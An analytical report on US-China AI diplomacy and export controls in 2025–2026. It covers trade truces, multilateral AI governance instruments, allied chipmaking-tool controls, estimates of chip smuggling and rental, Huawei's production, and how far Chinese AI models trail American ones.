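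The 2026 summits were similar. In September, the two sides agreed to keep working on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) describes this as $30 billion in each direction. They also extended the truce by two months, and China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Washington was still asking Beijing to restore rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels". The AI dialogue and the incident channel were in the same package, but neither government said it had given anything up to get them.

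China has wanted to negotiate over chip controls. It complained about them in Geneva in 2024, and in August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. But there is no public evidence that China offered safety commitments in return, or that the United States asked for them, though private offers are possible. When Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, he asked for 25% of the revenue. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

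Trading chips for safety commitments would be hard to arrange. Customs officers can count magnets as they arrive, and Washington can reinstate a tariff if the shipments stop. A promise to test models properly is much harder to check, and if China broke it, the United States couldn't recover the chips. Chinese officials, for their part, would worry about accepting lasting limits on their developers in return for licences that Washington could revoke. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai observe that both governments still find AI talks useful even though their rivalry over chips hasn't eased.

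Concessions on chips have so far come through trade talks that had little to do with safety, so the fear that AI talks would lead to them has not come true. But the AI and trade talks are less separate than they were in 2024, when diplomats and security officials ran the AI talks. The 2026 dialogue began inside the trade negotiations, and Bessent, who speaks for the United States on AI risks, also negotiates over tariffs and rare earths. That would make it easier to trade concessions on chips for a serious safety agreement, or for a few more months' supply of rare-earth magnets.

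Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before the Busan suspensions expire on 10 January. AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the future of the truce will probably be settled there.

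## The case for multilateral rules, and why the two powers hold back

The other leaders at the Miami summit had no part in the bargains between Trump and Xi, although those bargains affect their economies. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) concluded in September that neither power intends to slow down and that everyone else is outside the conversation. UN officials, along with many middle-sized powers and scholars, want many countries to write the rules together. The United States and China have both endorsed some multilateral declarations, but neither has accepted a binding multilateral limit on its AI developers.

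### The argument for shared rules

Advocates point out that the risks cross borders. If criminals use an AI model to break into banking software, banks in Portugal and Kenya can suffer no matter where the model was trained. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) notes that, in the week of the G20's September meeting on technology, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate threat to financial stability. Washington and Beijing could limit their own developers, but they would still depend on other governments to report attacks and share what they learned. Spain's representative told the UN General Assembly that AI needs "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names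 Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

Another argument is that rules last longer when the countries that have to enforce them have agreed to them. American chip controls rely on customs officers and data-centre companies in countries that had no vote on them, and some of those countries lose business by complying. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave poorer countries more time to comply and, later, funding, and every UN member has joined it. The comparison is limited because manufacturers could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, while AI developers have no cheap replacement for compute.

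The last argument is about fairness. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). All other countries share the remaining 10% or so. António Guterres said the panel would let states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, the Inquirer reported.

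But these countries don't all want the same thing. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A treaty on testing frontier models would do little for a government whose main problem is having no data centres. Advocates of strict safety rules would probably have to offer such countries computing power or training in return for their support.

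The UN's plans are much more modest than a treaty. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing national and regional schemes without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica proposed that interested countries agree by 2027 on common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. A Kenyan company could then test its X-ray-reading software once and use the results in Singapore and Brazil. Chatham House accepts that this process can't bind the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful to everyone else.

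Some advocates think the two powers are closer to accepting limits than they appear. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), points to similar steps in very different countries: China has published a framework for frontier risks, South Korea has passed a law, and the US Congress is debating thresholds and reporting rules. Similar national rules would make a treaty easier to write. But each government can still change its rules whenever it likes, which a treaty is meant to prevent.

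### What each power has signed

| Instrument | United States | China | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Signed, not ratified | Not a party; took no part in drafting | Yes, for countries that ratify it |
| Paris summit declaration (February 2025) | Refused | Signed | No |
| UN resolution creating the scientific panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | Did not block consensus | Joined consensus | No |
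| Declaration of the military AI summit in A Coruña (February 2026) | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | No |
| UN vote appointing the panel's members (February 2026) | Voted against | Voted in favour | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration (February 2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| First UN Global Dialogue (July 2026) | Took part at working level | Took part | No |
| G20 ministers' statement on technology (September 2026) | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | No |
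| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons (21 November 2026) | Opposed a treaty mandate, accepted a weaker text | Accepted the weaker text | No; it only starts work on a text |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Nothing to sign yet | Nothing to sign yet | No text yet |

The Council of Europe convention is the only item in the table that creates legal duties to regulate AI. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI is used in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have a good deal of choice over how to apply this to private companies, and the convention exempts national defence. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, but the United States hasn't ratified it. China is outside the Council of Europe and took no part in the drafting, so it needs an invitation to join, and its absence is not a refusal.

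The United States has been less consistent on voluntary declarations than the administration's language suggests. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit declaration. A year later, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads*. Neither declaration was binding, but the American endorsement of the second shows that Washington does not object to every shared statement on AI. The New Delhi text gave more attention to digital infrastructure, which suits the American government's aim of selling data centres abroad.

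In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. The United States turned against both within a month. In February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia. Ukraine abstained but supported the panel, objecting only to a Russian expert with links to a state-owned bank.

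China's support for multilateral texts is weaker when they concern its armed forces. Neither power endorsed the document from the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. At least one of them had supported each of the two earlier summits in the series, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. The number of endorsements also fell, from more than 60 in 2024 to 40 soon after the 2026 summit, though the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Some delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

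### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a negotiation on binding rules took place in Geneva in November 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were deciding whether to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

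A group of 50 states led by Ireland wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft that year, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

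The talks on a treaty mandate collapsed on 21 November after an all-night session. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), following the Guardian, attributes the collapse to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States. Both governments had opposed a binding mandate beforehand. Washington had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat (2026).

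China accepted the final text, which required every party's agreement. It has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, and armies have little interest in buying such a weapon.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham argues that AI may soon improve itself with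 little human involvement, so governments have to agree on human control first. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit.

Trump and Xi have both spoken in favour of human control, so the first guardrail could be fairly easy to agree on. Independent checks will be much harder, because neither government has shown any willingness to let foreign experts examine its leading developers. A compact that let each country appoint its own inspectors would add little to national law.

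Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both powers. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by POLITICO, adds that Burnham faces internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. He also inherits an awkward starting point, because in September 2026 the G20, under American chairmanship, called on its members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Canada had signalled that it would argue for more weight on public trust and safety, but all 20 countries eventually agreed to the statement, Howard Lutnick said, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

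### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments already have a multilateral body for export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and it explains much of why Washington acts on its own. The arrangement began work in 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia, but not China. Members keep a common list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, and each promises to control the listed items under its own law.

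The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Any CoCom member could veto another's sale, but Wassenaar members can't. If the United States refuses a licence for a sensitive machine and Japan later approves an almost identical sale, Japan only has to tell the other members. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and it has no inspectors or penalties.

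Adding an item to the lists requires consensus. Suppose American officials want to control a new machine for etching chips. Experts from the member countries discuss the proposal during the year, the full membership considers it in December, and each government then has to change its own rules. The process worked for chips as recently as December 2021, when the members agreed to control software for designing chips with a new type of transistor. BIS put the change into American law eight months later.

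Western officials say Russia has blocked most new entries to the control lists since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia buys chips through smugglers for its missiles, so it has an interest in keeping the lists out of date. Washington has responded by agreeing controls with smaller groups of countries. In September 2024, BIS introduced its own controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking tools, and let exporters ship these items without a licence to countries that adopted equivalent controls.

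Even if Russia were not a member, Wassenaar would have been a poor tool for the export controls the United States adopted in October 2022. Its founding documents say it will not target any state or group of states, and those controls were aimed mainly at China. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is also not a member.

### The arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan

Washington therefore went directly to Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies could most easily fill orders that American toolmakers had to refuse. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. In July, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September, the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which are one generation behind its extreme ultraviolet models but can still print fairly fine circuits.

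Almost a year had passed since the American controls, and Chinese chipmakers had used the time to stock up on machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. This stockpiling was a drawback of acting first and persuading allies afterwards, though negotiating within the Wassenaar Arrangement would probably have taken longer and might have produced nothing.

The understanding also depended on American pressure. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over some older ASML machines if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted a group of allies that included Japan and the Netherlands, so an ally that keeps its controls close to the American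 ones can decide on its own licences. The MATCH Act would increase that pressure.

Three governments could manage this because a handful of companies make the machines. The same method would be harder to apply to AI models, which developers in many countries can copy, adapt and run.

### Reasons the governments give

American officials openly oppose international bodies constraining the country's AI industry. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The American representative later called the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the organization's mandate. Before the G20 meeting in September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press other members not to set up new AI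 oversight bodies, Stan reported.

Washington's vote against the scientific panel is better explained by an objection to the UN gaining a role that could grow later, or to China's influence there, than by fear of being constrained. The panel can't regulate anyone, and its co-chairs have declined even to make policy recommendations. The first Trump administration also endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, along with similar ones at the G20.

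The White House gives the second reason in its 2025 AI Action Plan, where it complains that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly subject to Chinese influence. As CSIS points out, this is an odd reason to stay away, because American absence leaves China more room to lead. The administration prefers to spread American technology and let it set the standard. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Lutnick at the G20 meeting praising a statement that gives entrepreneurs "the confidence to invest in their ideas".

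Washington also forms its own groups. Pax Silica, a nonbinding American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on the economic opportunities of AI. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a State Department draft seen by Reuters. According to the draft, American officials planned to tell dozens of countries that joining China's AI framework would exclude them from the American-led coalition. Such a choice would be awkward for Kazakhstan, which has joined both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization.

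Officials also cite mistrust and the difficulty of checking what others do. Discussing a possible pause in AI development with the New York Times in 2025, Vance worried that the United States might stop while China carried on. But the administration treats verification as feasible in some areas. On 23 September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The November 2026 chip rule also relies on data centres being able to work out how much computing they provide to Chinese companies. Inspectors under a treaty could use similar counts.

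China presents its export controls as defensive and says it wants common rules. At the G20 meeting in September, vice commerce minister Jiang Chenghua supported the UN as the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai. But the undemanding wording of China's own proposals suggests that it too wants to avoid outside constraints, although it did comply with the WTO's ruling on rare earths.

### Motives that outsiders infer

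Analysts and critics add other explanations, which officials seldom offer as reasons for avoiding multilateral rules.

Speed is the most obvious advantage of national measures. The first chip controls began to take effect on the day BIS announced them, whereas the parties in Geneva have given experts two years to produce a text on autonomous weapons. But governments don't always use that speed. BIS took more than four years after the first controls to restrict remote access, and eighteen months to replace a rule it had already said it wouldn't enforce.

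National measures are also convenient because BIS and MOFCOM already have the legal powers they need, while an American treaty normally needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. That helps explain why presidents avoid treaties, but it doesn't explain why the United States refused to sign the voluntary declaration in Paris, which a president could have joined without the Senate. Ratification is hardly an obstacle for Beijing. China's legislature approved the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization less than four months after the signing ceremony.

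A government can also reverse its own policy at any time, as Washington did with the H20. Treaties are harder to leave, but it can be done. In 2019 the United States gave six months' notice and left a treaty with Russia that had banned medium-range missiles since the Cold War. The two powers don't always want flexibility, though. Congress wrote the coming ban on Chinese memory chips into law, so a president can't simply trade it away.

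The bargaining value of national controls is easier to document, since the H20 licences and the Busan truce were both part of trades between the two governments. Neither government could have traded away a rule shared with forty other countries. The best counterexample is the November 2026 rule on remote access. Washington could have offered at the Shenzhen summit to delay it in return for a concession, but let it take effect. It could still use the rule in a later bargain, as it did with the affiliates rule.

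CSIS infers that China has a different motive, which is to use the UN to weaken American leadership and win goodwill, especially while the United States withdraws. At the Security Council, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls. The inference is plausible, but China took the same position at the Bletchley summit in 2023, when the United States was still signing international statements on AI. American withdrawal is therefore not the reason for China's strategy, though it has made the strategy more rewarding.

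Domestic politics probably matters most in Washington, where it is also easiest to see. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that wanted the world to follow its AI policy while its own officials were divided over it. A government in that position would struggle to negotiate detailed international rules. But domestic politics explains the American votes at the UN better than it explains the chip controls. Biden signed the Council of Europe convention and supported the UN's work on AI, but he also imposed the October 2022 controls without waiting for other countries to agree.

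## Do the chip controls limit what Chinese developers can train?

The October 2022 controls assumed that Chinese developers would fall behind if they couldn't get enough good chips. They are short of chips, and several say the shortage is slowing them down. But they have far more computing power than the rules were supposed to leave them, and their best models trail American ones by months. How much of that gap the controls explain depends on how many restricted chips reach China, how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, how many good chips China makes, and how far behind its models really are.

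### How many restricted chips reach China

The most careful public estimate of smuggling, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate counts each chip by its speed relative to an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The middle figure would be roughly a third of the AI compute in China, and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

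Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling matters most because Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion has come to light, and 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as 80%. The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one handles. The two methods give middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

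The largest allegation involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though they explicitly allege only that $510 million of it reached China. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on preventing chip trafficking, reports that police arrested the owner of a Californian server business in October 2026 on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone to China. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these cases.

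The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) made an earlier estimate for 2024 alone. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same H100-based unit as Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
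|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but this is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would be. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

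In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, and the firm published no range for it. If all the chips were H100s, at about 760 per megawatt, there would be around 1.1 million. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total compute is probably higher than 1.1 million H100s would provide. The SemiAnalysis figure is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate if smuggling continued to grow in 2026.

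SemiAnalysis also uses public trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia first therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, can take that route too. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server, so SemiAnalysis suspects that many of them are AI servers.

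It values this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips at eight per server, which would draw roughly 0.4 gigawatts. Most of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore have arrived in earlier years or by routes that appear only in SemiAnalysis's private data. Epoch AI found a smaller discrepancy of the same kind in 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

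### Purchases by blacklisted institutions

Some restricted chips reach organisations that Washington has specifically tried to cut off. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two Nvidia H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000), according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. The university had also signed five contracts that year to rent Nvidia chips from companies in China. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records and found other universities and research institutes doing the same, several with close links to the defence industry.

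Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a smaller case. A state supercomputing centre on the Entity List awarded a $22,000 contract in June for Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers. The tender doesn't give the number of machines or make clear whether the cards were the standard version or one Nvidia makes for China. Nvidia sells the desktop computers openly in China, but institutions on the Entity List aren't supposed to get them.

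These purchases are far too small to train a frontier model, but they matter because a lot of military research doesn't need one. In April, an institute at the Xi'an university rented at least 24 A100s for 375,000 yuan to simulate structures and fluid flow. Export controls can limit how many chips China has, but they can't easily keep two dozen away from a particular laboratory once hundreds of thousands are in the country.

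The records also contain little information about where the chips came from. Some of the rented chips may have arrived legally, because Nvidia could sell A100s to most Chinese buyers without a US licence until August 2022, and A800s until October 2023.

In January the university paid about 441,000 yuan for seven months' access to a server with eight H200s. If it had the server to itself, it paid about $1.60 per chip per hour, which was cheap even by American standards. Renting a few restricted chips in China evidently wasn't hard at the time. Buying them in bulk costs more. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

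### The Megaspeed inquiry

The largest unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Radio Free Asia reports suspicions that a former Megaspeed executive helped Chinese clients get restricted chips.

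The roughly 50,000 missing chips could be in China, in storage or in data centres that the inventory left out. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted them. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

In November 2026, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described loan filings in which two Chinese companies listed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed. One item was a GB300 NVL72, a 72-chip rack weighing more than 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang had once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

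Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, replied that the rack was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed how it got from Malaysia to Shanghai. The filings show that Blackwell racks can end up in China, but not that Megaspeed sent this one. One rack would also account for only 72 of the missing chips.

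### Renting chips abroad

The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries, a practice that was mostly legal until November 2026. Renting could easily be the bigger source of compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, counts about 20 million H100-equivalents of American AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025, of which about 9 million were available to rent. If Chinese companies rented even 8% of those 9 million, they got more compute from renting than Epoch AI's middle estimate of what they got from smuggling. Cloud companies don't publish the share that Chinese companies actually rent.

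Tencent signed deals worth more than $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese cloud company, for access to Nvidia's B200 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Fudzilla's *Chinese AI Giants skirt export ban with GPU rentals* (2025).

Nvidia began to restrict this business shortly before Washington did. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company was requiring its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that, after the November 2026 rule, some sellers refused to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms. That is stricter than the law, since the rule still allows some renting without a licence.

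SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If all of that was rent, it would have paid for about 200,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year at late-November prices, or 40,000 for five years. But the total includes business that was only delayed. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion had run into delays or extra reviews, but that no deal had yet been reported cancelled. Some of these projects may go ahead once the owners have licences or other customers.

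Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and that data centres in Asia were trying to sell their capacity to American buyers. A 7% fall is modest for a market that had just lost many of its Chinese customers, which suggests that demand elsewhere is strong enough to absorb much of the capacity they gave up.

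Renting also gives Washington some control that it loses when chips enter China. Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, argue that it could monitor what Chinese developers do on rented chips and cut them off almost instantly, while the profits went to American companies. They would rather restrict chipmaking tools. The argument depends on monitoring, and ChinaTalk says Washington still needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require cloud companies to identify who is using their chips. Ending a rental also would not undo training already completed on those chips.

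### How many chips China can make

If Chinese developers could no longer smuggle or rent chips, they would depend on the chips they already have and on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of AI compute to fall relative to Nvidia's, from less than 4% in 2026 to about 1% by 2028, if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei could make more chips and still fall further behind, because Nvidia is growing so quickly. Epoch AI notes Nvidia's claim that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell.

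The processor itself is not the main bottleneck. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, could process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. A wafer holds about 80 of the large pieces of silicon, called dies, that go into Huawei's Ascend processors. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's AI chips were usable, up from 20% a year earlier. At that yield, each month's production of 20,000 wafers would give 640,000 good dies. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so that would be enough for almost four million 910Cs a year.

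Huawei makes far fewer than that. SemiAnalysis estimated its 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, some of them using dies that TSMC had made before Washington intervened. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, a market that South Korean and American companies dominate. Washington restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, but news of the plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. China's CXMT is trying to make the memory, and its progress will largely determine how many AI chips Huawei can finish once the stockpile runs out.

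The Washington think tank IFP (2026) estimated in March that Trump's H200 policy could allow sales of up to a million chips, about four times as much compute as China could manufacture in 2026. That implies domestic production of roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November equal more than two years of Chinese output.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, and *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* describes its performance as competitive. Nvidia's comparable rack has 72 chips, so Huawei's approach uses more processors and memory, both of which Huawei is short of. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

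Chinese chips are also worse in practice than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, concludes that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. The production figures support his conclusion about Huawei quite strongly. Whether the controls are worth keeping also depends on how they affect Chinese models.

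### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

Tests of public models probably understate the difference between American and Chinese models. American developers keep some of their strongest models private or give them only to selected customers, while Chinese developers release most of theirs. A Chinese model can also match an American one on standard tests and still do worse at long or unusual tasks.

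Even so, the lag is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI compute as China since 2022. If leading developers increase their compute fivefold each year, a sevenfold disadvantage should put a country about 15 months behind. A nine-month lag would correspond to having about a third of the leader's compute. This calculation is crude, since national totals are a poor guide to how much compute any one company can use for training, but it suggests that Chinese developers have found some way to compensate.

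Chinese developers still say they need more chips. According to IFP, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, gives more recent examples. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another leading developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which the new rule could delay until early 2027 or later.

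One of the sources blamed part of Z.AI's existing delay on OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at stopping distillation of their models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says DeepSeek has also run into both the chip curbs and the tighter limits on distillation.

### Why the lag is hard to explain

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Chinese companies had nothing comparable to ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022. That was less than two months after the October controls, which had barely had time to affect Chinese developers. Some of today's lag may therefore have other causes, and a lack of money is a likely one. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. DeepSeek's chief executive may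 be right about his own company, but most developers with so much less revenue would buy fewer chips even without the controls.

Stockpiles make the controls look weaker than they are, at least for a few years. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on H800s, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China until October 2023. Huawei was still using foreign memory and dies made by TSMC long after it lost access to new supplies. The success of Chinese models in 2024 and 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what developers can do once those stocks run out.

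Efficiency gains have a similar effect. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two or three trillion. A model with fewer parameters, or weights, usually needs less computing. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for such gains. But American developers can copy any method a Chinese company publishes and use it on far more chips, so efficiency doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

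Distillation does narrow the gap, because the follower benefits from the leader's spending. It also makes the effect of chip controls hard to isolate. If Chinese releases slow in 2027, the cause could be the rental rule, the new safeguards against distillation, or both.

Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortage. It has declined to admit the H200s in Hong Kong, which contain almost as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. That part of the shortage shouldn't be attributed to American controls.

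### What the evidence means for denial and for selling

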